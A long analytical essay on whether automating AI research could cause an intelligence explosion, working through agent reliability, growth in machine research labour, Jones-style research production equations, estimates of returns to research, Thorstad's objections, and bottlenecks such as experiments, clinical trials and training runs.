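A model that succeeds half the time on two-hour tasks may not be reliable enough to use for them. The task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time is shorter, often much shorter. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours in October 2026, and 35% of those lasting four to eight hours. An S-shaped curve through these two points puts the 50% length at a little over two hours and the 80% length at about 16 minutes. The 16-minute figure is a rough extrapolation,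 since both estimates are for much longer tasks.

The difference matters most when people have to check the results. Suppose a developer has 5,000 researchers, and each can check 20 pieces of machine work a day:

- With pieces at the 50% length, 50,000 of the 100,000 pieces succeed, and together they replace about 14,000 days of human work.
- With pieces at the 80% length, 80,000 succeed, but they replace only about 2,700 days.

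Both numbers are far below 4 million because the checkers are now the bottleneck. Longer pieces yield more work per check, but only if the checkers notice the failures. If a hidden mistake could ruin a month of later work, the 80% length is safer to plan around. If software can test the results automatically, the checkers no longer limit the count, and a 50% success rate wastes only half the computing.

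Reliability also differs between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. Reliability can improve quickly, too. On tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% in March to 35% in October, so the same number of attempts produced 2.7 times as many successes.

### How fast the supply grows

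In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the intellectual work AI can do is growing more than twentyfold a year. They combine trends in the efficiency of initial training, improvements made after it, the size of training runs, and the computing power available to run models.

In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) show how such trends multiply. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on hardware, and better algorithms make a given amount of computing go about three times as far. The product is 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to ten. They also cite a newer estimate of six for algorithms. Using that figure doubles the product to 22.5, so the estimated growth depends heavily on this one uncertain input.

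Chan and colleagues report that the number of American researchers grew a hundredfold over seven decades, or about 7% a year. If machine labour grew twentyfold a year, it would grow a hundredfold in about 18 months.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that their conclusion holds even if progress slows greatly. If progress fell to half its current rate, twentyfold yearly growth would become about 4.5-fold, because the growth that now takes one year would take two. Over a decade, that would still multiply the supply by about 3 million. They conclude that current trends would have to stop almost completely for business to go on as usual.

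Several things could slow the growth:

- **Spending.** At 2.5 times a year, investment in hardware would be more than 9,000 times larger after a decade. Genewein and colleagues calculate that without this growth, the computing cost of a fixed piece of work would still fall at least fourfold a year.
- **Bigger models.** More capable systems may need much more computing for each copy, and competition may force companies to use them.
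- **Other uses.** Developers may spend the additional computing on experiments or on producing training data.

The estimate is weakest where it converts better models into more workers. More efficient training produces a more capable model, not more models. Chan and colleagues also count gains in capability as a proportional increase in researchers, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". It could be wrong in either direction, since a small gain might make a previously impossible task possible, while a huge number of mediocre researchers might never replace one brilliant one.

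### Fifty times a human week

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in the newsletter Noahpinion, claims that an automated researcher would do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a human. He writes that today's AIs already work at about ten times human speed and can also work nights and weekends, and he multiplies these two advantages. A week has 168 hours, 4.2 times a 40-hour working week, so multiplying by ten gives 42. A person who takes six weeks off works about 1,840 of the year's 8,760 hours, which raises the result to 48.

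The multiplication is fine, but the factor of ten is harder to defend. Epoch AI estimates that people think at about 380 words a minute, or 8.3 tokens a second. A model writing 83 tokens a second is ten times as fast, but it doesn't necessarily finish work ten times as fast. At that speed, the 800,000 to 8 million tokens that GPT-5 needs for a day of software work would take between 2.7 and 27 hours, so it could be anywhere from three times faster than a person to three times slower. For translation, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest, so a factor of ten may be too low.

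With a speed of three, the 48 becomes about 14. Patel is describing future automated researchers that are as good as the best humans, and they might waste fewer tokens. But one that spends most of its week waiting for experiments to finish won't reach either number.

### Why a faster worker differs from more workers

In the calculation above, a hundred copies at human speed count the same as ten copies at ten times human speed, but they aren't equally useful. Suppose a proof has 30 steps, each depending on the one before, and each step takes a mathematician a day. A worker ten times faster finishes in three days, while ten workers at human speed still need 30 days unless they find a way to split up the proof.

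More workers also need more coordination. Ten people can form 45 pairs, but a thousand can form almost half a million, which is why large organisations have teams and managers. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) points out that social scientists have studied for a century how size, hierarchy and disagreement affect groups, but that AI developers have used almost none of this research. The economist Phil Trammell, in a July 2026 report featured on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, argues that the difficulty of dividing work and combining the results could hold back even millions of automated researchers.

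Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. If ten independent reviewers each miss an error one time in five, all ten miss it about once in ten million times. If the reviewers are copies that all miss the same errors, all ten miss it one time in five.

Talking to each other doesn't always help AI agents. *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, an article on the Croatian technology site Bug.hr, describes a study by researchers linked to NTT Research and Harvard. Each agent saw part of a national flag, and the group had to agree on the country. Groups of 16 did best. Smaller groups had too little evidence, and larger ones split into opposing camps whose members confirmed each other's guesses. This was one artificial game, so the best group size can't be generalized to other tasks.

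### The dispute over agent swarms

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam argues that large groups of agents solve many problems faster but add little ability to solve harder ones. In the clearest evidence he found on larger groups, each multiplication of the number of agents brought the same small gain or a smaller one. He doubts that millions of copies of today's models would keep making the conceptual breakthroughs that he thinks self-sustaining AI progress will need, though he admits the data are limited.

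Naam contrasts this with Chan and colleagues' assumption that doubling research labour raises the rate of software improvement about 2.6 times. Their number comes from data on human researchers, and they warn that models like theirs may not hold for extremely large amounts of labour. Naam also reports that token use per researcher at OpenAI grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold. If that relationship held, doubling the number of experiments would take roughly a thousand times as many tokens. Experiments need chips as well as ideas, so a chip shortage may explain part of the small rise in experiments.

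Agents have only recently begun learning to cooperate, so experiments on models without this training could understate what swarms can do. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages, and encourages them to reach goals together. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, in 88 hours. That is about 100 years of running time for a single agent. But without a comparison with smaller groups, the result doesn't show how much the last 9,000 agents added.

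The best reply is in Noahpinion's *A golden age of science is coming*, which points out that more agents can work on many different questions at once, whether or not they solve any single one faster. Naam's argument is a good reason not to multiply by the number of copies when everything depends on one hard idea. But developing a battery also involves testing designs for thousands of parts and processes, and a larger workforce can help with this even if no copy is cleverer than the others.

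## From more research work to faster progress

Seven hundred thousand extra researchers would speed up battery development, but not in proportion to their number, because they would duplicate some of each other's work and soon run out of easy improvements. Economists have an equation that accounts for both effects, and forecasters can use it to convert effective research labour into a pace of progress.

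### The research production equation

The equation comes from a model of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. For a single technology, it is

growth rate of *A* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

*A* is the level of the technology, such as the energy a battery stores per kilogram. *L* is effective research labour, and *δ* is a constant for how productive researchers in the field are.

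The exponent *λ* (lambda) describes how much extra researchers speed up progress when they all work at the same time. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast because they get in each other's way, which economists call "stepping on toes".

The exponent *β* (beta) describes diminishing returns to research. If *β* is 1, the same workforce improves a technology at half the percentage rate once the technology is twice as good. Economists call this "fishing out", because people catch the easy fish first.

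In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues measured how quickly ideas run out. They divided each field's yearly growth by its effective number of researchers, which is research spending divided by the wages of highly skilled workers. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Across the American economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed, so growth per researcher has fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. Bloom and colleagues also found declines in crop and medical research.

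These declines depend on measuring progress in percentages. A chip researcher in 2014 added far more transistors per year than one in 1971, but those additions were a smaller percentage of what was already there. Taking *λ* as 1, Bloom and colleagues put *β* at about 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for the whole economy, so the extent to which ideas get harder to find varies widely.

### What a lasting speed-up takes

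For a technology to keep growing at a steady rate, *L*^*λ* has to rise exactly as fast as *A*^*β*. If labour grows at a rate *n* and the technology at a rate *g*, this means that *λn* = *βg*, so

*g* = (*λ* ÷ *β*) × *n*

In the long run, the pace of progress depends on how fast the research workforce grows, not on its size. If 4% yearly growth in research labour sustains today's pace, sustaining ten times that pace needs growth of about 40% a year. At that rate, compounded continuously, the workforce would be about 55 times larger after a decade. The number of human researchers could not grow this fast for long, because there aren't enough people.

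Suppose the workforce becomes ten times larger overnight and then goes back to growing at 4% a year. With *λ* at 1, progress is ten times faster on the first day. After five years it is 3.8 times faster than today, after ten years 2.5 times, and after twenty years 1.7 times. Progress slows because the larger workforce uses up the easy improvements sooner and grows no faster than before.

The gains last, though. The technology makes about 44 years of ordinary progress in the first ten years, and its lead over the old path eventually settles at about 58 years. A single large jump in labour can therefore justify a forecast of several decades' progress in one decade, but not a forecast that the next decade will be just as fast.

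### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse use an equation of this kind to estimate how much research labour would bring a century of technological progress within ten years. The calculation has four steps:

1. **Count the work in an ordinary century.** If human research effort keeps growing at 4% a year, researchers will do about 1,340 times as much work over the next century as they do this year.
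2. **Fit it into ten years.** With *λ* at 1, it makes no difference when the work happens. A workforce that roughly doubles every year gets through 1,340 years' worth of today's work in a decade, and ends up about 900 times as large. MacAskill and Moorhouse say "600 or more" in one place and roughly 1,000 in another.
3. **Compare this with the supply.** Their decade begins when AI systems match the combined research work of all humans. In their conservative case, the training runs have stopped growing by then, and AI research effort grows only fivefold a year. That still multiplies it by ten million in ten years, which is enough for over 300 years of progress.
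4. **Allow for what thinking can't do.** Because research also needs experiments and equipment, they raise the requirement tenfold, to 10,000. The conservative supply is still a thousand times larger.

In the earlier example, 40% growth made the workforce only 55 times larger in a decade. Fitting a century of progress into ten years requires a far larger increase, because progress starts at today's pace and has to speed up within those ten years.

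Diminishing returns matter little here. The exponent *β* drops out because the observed 4% already reflects how fast ideas get harder to find. The exponent *λ* still matters, but the supply is so large that *λ* can be quite low. With *λ* at 0.5, the workforce would have to grow about 27,000-fold, or 270,000-fold with the tenfold allowance. Without that allowance, a ten-million-fold increase would be enough if *λ* were at least about 0.27.

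The argument depends most on the assumption that thinking can replace nearly everything else that research uses. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that researchers could reuse old data, run simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years planning the best experiments. But they chose their tenfold allowance as a conservative round number rather than deriving it from data on laboratories. If a field needs a fixed number of experiments for each advance, multiplying its thinkers by 10 million won't help any more than multiplying them by 10,000. Their result also depends on machines reaching the starting point, which they think is likely within two decades.

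### When progress enlarges the workforce

Better batteries don't do battery research, but better AI can do AI research. Suppose that machines do all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies. Labour is then proportional to the level of the technology, so *L* = *kA*, where *k* is a constant. Putting this into the research production equation gives

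growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

where *c* is another constant. Each doubling of *A* doubles the workforce, which multiplies the speed of research by 2^*λ*. It also makes the next doubling harder, by a factor of 2^*β*. If *λ* is larger than *β*, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and if *λ* is smaller, each takes more. The returns to research effort, *r*, are *λ* ÷ *β*, so progress accelerates when *r* is above 1 and fades when it is below 1.

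Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One machine researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency, which doubles the number of researchers. In their first example, each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last. Two researchers take three months to write the next six papers, and four researchers take four and a half months to write the 18 after that, so progress slows. In their second example, each doubling needs only one and a half times as many papers as the last. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and in theory infinitely many of them fit into eight months.

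If *r* is below 1, progress slows over time instead of running away, but it can still be very fast for a while. When machines first take over all the research, the workforce also makes a one-time jump. Eth and Davidson guess that this jump could cut the time software takes to double from about six months to one or two. If the first doubling took one month and *r* were 0.7, each doubling would take 35% longer than the last, but software would still improve about 30-fold in a little under a year.

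### How large the returns are

Nobody has observed fully automated AI research, so people estimate *r* from research by humans. They can do this because, in the formula for steady progress, *λ* ÷ *β* equals the technology's growth rate divided by its workforce's growth rate. If software improves by 28% a year while the number of programmers grows by 7%, *r* is 4. Eth and Davidson get this figure for algorithms in general, but warn against trusting it much.

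Eth and Davidson put more weight on work by Epoch AI, which estimated an *r* of 1.4 for image-recognition software, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson raise their estimate to between 1 and 4 to allow for improvements that these studies leave out. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of computing power for experiments, which researchers with a fixed stock of chips would lack.

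Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill produced newer estimates of *r* in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025). For each of three subfields of AI, they compared past gains in training efficiency with the number of people who had published papers in it. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with 90% ranges of 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2. Two of the three subfields could therefore easily have an *r* below 1.

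Chan and colleagues use these estimates to argue that the pace of AI progress could rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. They average the three subfields, which gives a *λ* of 1.40 and a *β* of 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the pace by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes only 76% as long. It takes about 8.5 doublings for the pace to rise tenfold. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency, and add up nine doublings to be safe:

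4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The arithmetic is right, but the answer varies greatly across the range of estimates for *r*. The table changes only *r*, keeping *β* at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Time to a tenfold pace | Software improvement by then |
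|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | never | – |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 31 months | 90,000-fold |
| 1.39 (Chan and colleagues) | 24% shorter | 17 months | 370-fold |
| 1.9 | 47% shorter | 9 months | 13-fold |

With an *r* of 1.2, software would have to become about 90,000 times better before progress was ten times faster. Returns would have to stay that high throughout that improvement, although everyone in this debate expects them to fall eventually. With an *r* of 1.9, a 13-fold improvement would be enough.

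The *λ* of 1.40 behind Chan and colleagues' 2.6-fold gain from doubling research labour is also strange, because it implies that researchers never get in each other's way. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) gives 1 as the usual upper limit. If *λ* were 1 and *β* stayed at 1.01, *r* would be 0.99 and progress wouldn't accelerate. That *r* is probably too low, because we can estimate the ratio of the two exponents from past growth rates more reliably than either exponent alone. Keeping the ratio at 1.39 and setting *λ* to 1 lowers *β* to 0.72, and progress then reaches the tenfold pace after 23 months.

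A likely reason for the high figure is that computing power grew along with the number of researchers, so the estimates credit people with gains that came partly from chips. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would make *r* too high. They list further doubts that could push it either way:

- **Who counts as a researcher.** Counting only authors within a subfield leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas it used. If their numbers grew at a different rate, the estimate of *r* is wrong.
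- **What counts as progress.** The estimates use the computing needed to train a model, but the number of copies depends on the computing needed to run one.
- **What the estimates leave out.** Most of them ignore improvements made after the initial training, which would raise *r*.

Their calculation is cautious in one respect, because it starts from today's pace and leaves out the jump in speed that a sudden supply of machine researchers should bring. Eth and Davidson are among the paper's many authors, so its agreement with their earlier report isn't independent support. MacAskill and Moorhouse, drawing on similar evidence, give a roughly 50% chance that AI research would accelerate itself, which seems fair given how uncertain the estimates are.

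### Thorstad's objections and the replies

Thorstad disputes runaway growth in machine intelligence, which is a stronger claim than a tenfold pace of progress. In his 2022 working paper, he called the assumptions behind runaway growth "implausible". In the version accepted by *Philosophical Studies*, he calls them "undersupported", which is easier to defend.

Thorstad's argument from diminishing returns begins with the record of other fields. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. He argues that machines can't escape this pattern, because the easiest discoveries are made first no matter who does the research. Even a mild decline in returns becomes severe when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

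Eth and Davidson build into their model the assumption that ideas get harder to find, and ask whether the workforce grows fast enough to make up for it. Showing that research gets harder doesn't settle this without showing how quickly. In Thorstad's own example of computer chips, research effort grew about 7% a year and the number of transistors on a chip grew about 35%, so *r* was about 5. That counts spending on equipment as well as people, and *r* for labour alone would be lower. Still, *r* can be far above 1 even when research productivity falls 18-fold, as it did for chips. For the whole economy, where Bloom and colleagues put *β* at 3.1, *r* is only about a third.

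Thorstad is most convincing against Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom assumed that a roughly constant amount of effort had doubled the capacity of machines every 18 months, and inferred that improvement gets easier as machines improve. But Bloom and colleagues' figures for chips show that the effort had not been constant. Eth and Davidson's argument doesn't depend on Bostrom's assumption, because *r* can be above 1 even if each improvement is harder than the last.

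Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck is enough to slow the process, much as serial time limits the speed-up in the battery example. Eth and Davidson reply that with more efficient software, experiments and training runs also need less computing power, so some bottlenecks could ease as progress continues. This suggests that bottlenecks might not stop the process, but it doesn't show how much they would slow it. Eth and Davidson themselves say that nobody can be confident either way.

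Physical limits are a weaker objection, at least to a limited acceleration. There is a best possible program for a given chip, and *r* must fall to zero as software approaches it. But Eth and Davidson see no reason why that limit should lie just above human ability, since people were only the first animals clever enough to do science. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that training a language model takes very roughly 100,000 times as much computation as a person's brain uses by adulthood. If so, there is plenty of room for improvement, though nobody knows how much of it researchers could achieve.

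The replies are weakest in answering Thorstad's objection about intelligence itself. He points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather forecasts and the prediction of protein shapes. The best chips have 33 million times as many transistors as in 1972, but hardly anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. Eth and Davidson avoid the problem by measuring software by the amount of work it does, so twice as many copies count as a doubling even if none of them is more intelligent. Ord says such models describe a "labour explosion", which he considers a lower bound because the machines could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

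Even the step from more copies to more labour is open to dispute. In *rebooting the singularity*, a forum post about a paper that answers recent critics of the singularity hypothesis, Davidson's co-author defends this step by imagining a talented engineer called Ava. A laboratory has to hire weaker candidates as it grows, but each copy of Ava would be as good as the first. A commenter objects that a company of only Avas would share all of her blind spots. Both points seem right, so copying probably works well for the first few hundred researchers and less well after that.

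The replies make a self-sustaining acceleration of research plausible, which is enough to matter for forecasts of AI progress. But they do not show that machines will become thousands of times more intelligent than people, so Thorstad's main conclusion largely stands.

### How long each round takes

Theoretical work published in 2026 has made both sides' claims more precise. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues considered improvements in both chips and software. Chan and colleagues report the paper's finding that fast enough automation of research on both could in principle cause an explosion, even if some tasks remained hard to automate. Better chips might therefore help sustain the loop, rather than software having to sustain it alone.

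In the standard equation, any *r* that stays above 1 leads to infinite progress on a fixed date, as Kremer's simplest model did for population. Nobody expects that to happen, and Ord shows that accelerating growth doesn't mathematically require it. If the amount by which *A* rises each year is proportional to *A* × log *A*, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, yet *A* is still finite on every future date. So evidence that AI progress is accelerating wouldn't by itself show that it would become infinite on a fixed date.

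The more practical part of his paper is about what he calls the generation time, which is how long it takes one AI system to help build a better one. Progress can't reach infinity on a fixed date unless this time shrinks towards zero, however large the improvement in each generation. This condition is hidden in models that treat improvement as continuous.

It affects the 17-month calculation too. The doublings there take 4.5 months, 3.4 months, 2.6 months and so on, down to about 16 days for the ninth. Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can currently take three months or more. From the third doubling onwards, software has to become twice as good in less time than one such run. Developers might manage this by improving a model after its initial training, or by making the runs shorter. But if each generation takes at least a month and makes the software twice as good, progress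 would level off at one doubling a month, which is 4.5 times today's pace, and would never reach ten times.

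## Steps that more thinking does not shorten

Serial time limits every field, not only AI research. How much it slows a project depends on how much serial time the project needs and how much of that time cleverer work can replace.

### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl described the simplest case in 1967. He pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only those parts of a program that the processors can share. If a share *p* of a project's time becomes *s* times faster and the rest doesn't change, then

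speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

In the battery example, thinking, coordination and waiting for people took 60% of the time. Even if infinitely fast machines cut that to zero, the other 40% would remain, so the transition could be at most 2.5 times faster (1 ÷ 0.4).

Once this work is ten times faster, it takes up only 13% of the shortened project, so speeding it up further gains little. Halving the time spent on the other steps would then shorten the project by 43%. Faster thinking alone can make a project ten times faster only if thinking took at least 90% of the original time.

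In Amdahl's law, the other steps are fixed, but chemists with far more time to think might choose their tests so well that they need only half as many.

### How far thinking can replace experiments

Economists allow for this with a constant-elasticity production function. With two equally weighted inputs, it is

output = (½*T*^(−*k*) + ½*E*^(−*k*))^(−1/*k*), where *k* = (1 − *σ*) ÷ *σ*

*T* is the amount of thinking and *E* is the number of experiments, both relative to today, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between them. If *σ* is below 1, each input limits what the other can achieve. With experiments held at today's level, unlimited thinking multiplies output by at most 2^(*σ* ÷ (1 − *σ*)). This limit is 2 when *σ* is 0.5 and 16 when *σ* is 0.8.

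| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the thinking | With 1,000 times | With unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |

Amdahl's law is the case where the elasticity is 0.5 and each input's weight is its share of the time. At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, *T*^½ × *E*^½, and every tenfold increase in thinking multiplies output by 3.2.

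Elasticities of 0.8 and 1 give nearly the same output with ten times the thinking, but completely different outputs with unlimited thinking. Data from a modest increase in research labour may therefore not show what a millionfold increase would do.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, models research effort as a Cobb-Douglas function of thinking and equipment. It gives thinking a weight of 0.7, because labour accounts for about 70% of American research spending. Fitting a century of progress into a decade would require research effort to grow about 900-fold. With a fixed stock of equipment, that would take about 17,000 times as much thinking, far less than the ten-million-fold growth the paper projects even in its conservative case. But a Cobb-Douglas function assumes that the elasticity of substitution between thinking and equipment is 1. If it were 0.8,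 research effort with the same equipment could never grow more than 123-fold, no matter how much thinking increased. A century of progress would fit into a decade only if the elasticity were above about 0.85, or if laboratories and equipment also multiplied during the decade.

MacAskill and Moorhouse add that fixed lags of a few years would delay the century of progress but not prevent it. That is true if the wait happens only once. But if every round of research includes a two-year wait, at most five rounds fit into a decade.

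### What economists know about the elasticity

Nobody has measured this elasticity for science as a whole. The nearest evidence is about machines and workers in the wider economy. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites a review of many studies that favours 0.3, and two newer studies that estimate 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. It treats these figures as upper limits on the elasticity between individual tasks, because firms can also respond to cheaper machines by automating more tasks.

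They also point out that computers' share of American business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. An elasticity of substitution below 1 predicts this, because the price of an input that becomes abundant then falls faster than its quantity grows.

These figures make an elasticity well below 1 a reasonable starting guess for the economy. They are weaker evidence about research, where a good idea can sometimes make a series of experiments unnecessary.

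### The weak-links model

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3 in a model of how automation affects growth. Production requires many tasks, each of which a person or a machine can do, and firms automate a task once a machine can do it more cheaply. Part of the economy's output pays for research that improves the machines. In the version based on American business since 1950, machines improve at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, who improve by 0.5% a year. New ideas become harder to find at about the rate that Bloom and colleagues estimated for the whole economy.

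In this model, Jones and Tonetti suppose that machines take over intellectual work worth a third of the economy and do it with infinite productivity. Even then, output rises by less than a fifth, because the other two-thirds of the work hasn't changed. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.75, output would instead more than triple.

They then simulated two futures:

- If automation continues as it has in American business, economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been without the acceleration.
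- If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

Growth accelerates because automation produces more ideas, which lead to more automation. The acceleration is slow because the tasks that people still do limit total output, so improving existing machines adds little. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, American business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. If people always have to do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. Spending contributes to this slowdown because, as Faster, Please!'s *AI anxiety* explains, when automated services become cheap, people spend more of their income on things like health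 care and education, which depend on human time.

The results are preliminary and have changed between drafts. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes an earlier prediction that AI would raise output by only 4% by 2040, and thinks weak links explain much of the gap between economists and AI researchers. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects automation to come sooner than in even the fastest simulation, and so predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040.

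One reasonable objection is that both simulations take their pace from industries whose machines could not do general intellectual work. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) observes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. A machine that chose good hypotheses would remove this weak link. That change might happen much faster than past automation, and growth in the model would then speed up sooner.

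*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a similar model for AI research. It distinguishes AI that does more work with the same computing power from AI that can take over tasks only people could do before. If the tasks are poor substitutes for one another, more efficient AI soon adds little, and progress depends more on whether AI can do the tasks still left to people.

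These models are mainly about work that machines can't do yet. An experiment that takes two years no matter who runs it is a different problem, because automating the researcher's job doesn't shorten the experiment.

### Amodei's five limiting factors

Amodei lists five things that could hold back even very intelligent machines: the speed of the outside world, missing data, inherent complexity, constraints from humans, and the laws of physics. He expects such machines to find ways around many of these limits over time, but not around the laws of physics.

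Many human cells divide about once a day in a laboratory dish, so one cell takes about 20 days to become a million. A biologist can start with more cells or fill more dishes, but thinking harder won't make the cells divide faster.

Physicists predicted the Higgs particle in 1964 but found it only in 2012, after building a sufficiently powerful accelerator. More theorists could have invented more theories in the meantime, but they couldn't have told which was right without the accelerator's data. Sometimes the data already exist and nobody has made full use of them. The AI system AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had worked out during the previous half-century. This is good evidence that better analysis can replace new experiments, but only in fields that already have such an archive.

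Chaotic systems are hard to predict far ahead because tiny differences grow quickly. If errors double every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast by only ten days. Machine-learning weather models have matched or beaten conventional forecasts using much less computation, but they still can't predict a particular storm months ahead. Engineers often don't need such predictions. An aircraft designer can make a wing strong enough for turbulence without predicting each gust.

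Human constraints include rules about what researchers may do to people. The quickest way to test a vaccine is to infect volunteers deliberately, but doctors won't do that with a deadly disease they can't treat. It can work for treatable diseases, and in 2016 American regulators approved a cholera vaccine based on such a trial.

Even a physical limit may apply only to one design. A solar cell with a single layer of silicon can turn at most about 29% of sunlight into electricity. Researchers have added a layer of a different material to the silicon and made laboratory cells that convert more than 34%.

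A reader in the LessWrong discussion *dario amodei machines of loving grace* thinks Amodei gives these limits too much weight, because nobody can be confident that they have no workarounds. Amodei partly agrees. In a passage of his essay reprinted on the website Brothers Judd, he argues that tools such as CRISPR are powerful because they "cut through intrinsic complexity and data limitations". These tools support the reader's point that many limits have workarounds. But finding one can take decades, and the examples don't show that machines will find one for every limit.

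### Animals, patients and batteries

Some of the longest waits come from studying ageing. A laboratory mouse lives for two or three years, so testing whether a drug prolongs its life can take about that long. Researchers can use worms that live for only a few weeks, but what works in worms may not work in mammals. They can also start with old mice. In 2009 researchers reported that the drug rapamycin extended the lives of mice even when treatment began at about 20 months of age, a late start that cut the wait by more than half.

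Running experiments in parallel helps most when they don't depend on each other. Testing a thousand compounds for a year each takes only one year if a laboratory can test them all at once. Saving time this way is much harder when each result determines the next experiment. Suppose each test takes a year, has ten possible results, and calls for a different follow-up after each result. Three rounds normally take three tests and three years. To finish in one year, a laboratory would have to run every possible follow-up alongside the first test, which makes 1 + 10 + 100, or 111, tests. Machines could plan all of these, but someone would still have to pay for them. Some follow-ups cannot run early because they need a material that the previous experiment produces.

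Clinical trials have a similar trade-off between size and length. If a trial must record 300 heart attacks to give a clear answer and patients have a 1% risk each year, it can follow 6,000 people for five years or 30,000 people for one. The larger trial saves four years, but it would miss the benefit of a drug that takes three years to have an effect.

Doctors can sometimes measure an early sign of whether a drug works instead of waiting for the final outcome. Regulators approve HIV drugs based on the amount of virus in patients' blood, which changes long before anyone could count the deaths prevented. But early signs can mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting them to prevent deaths. A large trial then found that two of these drugs more than doubled the death rate. More intelligence might help find better early signs,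 but somebody still has to check them against what eventually happens to patients.

Battery testing offers some of the best evidence that choosing experiments better can save time. In *Closed-loop optimization of fast-charging protocols for batteries with machine learning* (2020), Attia, Grover and colleagues looked for the fast-charging method that wore batteries out least. They predicted each battery's lifetime from its first 100 charges and used the predictions to choose what to test next. They searched 224 charging methods in 16 days, and estimated that testing every method until the batteries wore out would have taken more than 500 days.

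This is about a thirtyfold saving, though the predictions relied on earlier batteries that the researchers had charged until they failed. A new battery chemistry might need new long tests before anyone could trust such predictions. In the earlier battery example, discovery and development included three years of serial time. Cutting those three years to one would raise the speed-up for the whole transition from 2.2 to 2.8. Even removing them would raise it only to 3.2, because construction and adoption include another five years of waiting.

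Simulation has replaced some physical tests. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, and its scientists use computer models to help judge whether the old weapons still work. These models rely on laboratory experiments and data from more than a thousand earlier explosions. Simulation works best where scientists understand the physics and can check the results. It is much less reliable for predicting what a new drug will do in a human body.

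### Training runs and AI experiments

AI research has to wait for models to train. Training adjusts a model in many small steps, each starting from the result of the last, so beyond a certain point extra chips don't make a run much shorter. Improving models after their initial training could avoid some of this wait, but Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence of how much long runs would limit progress.

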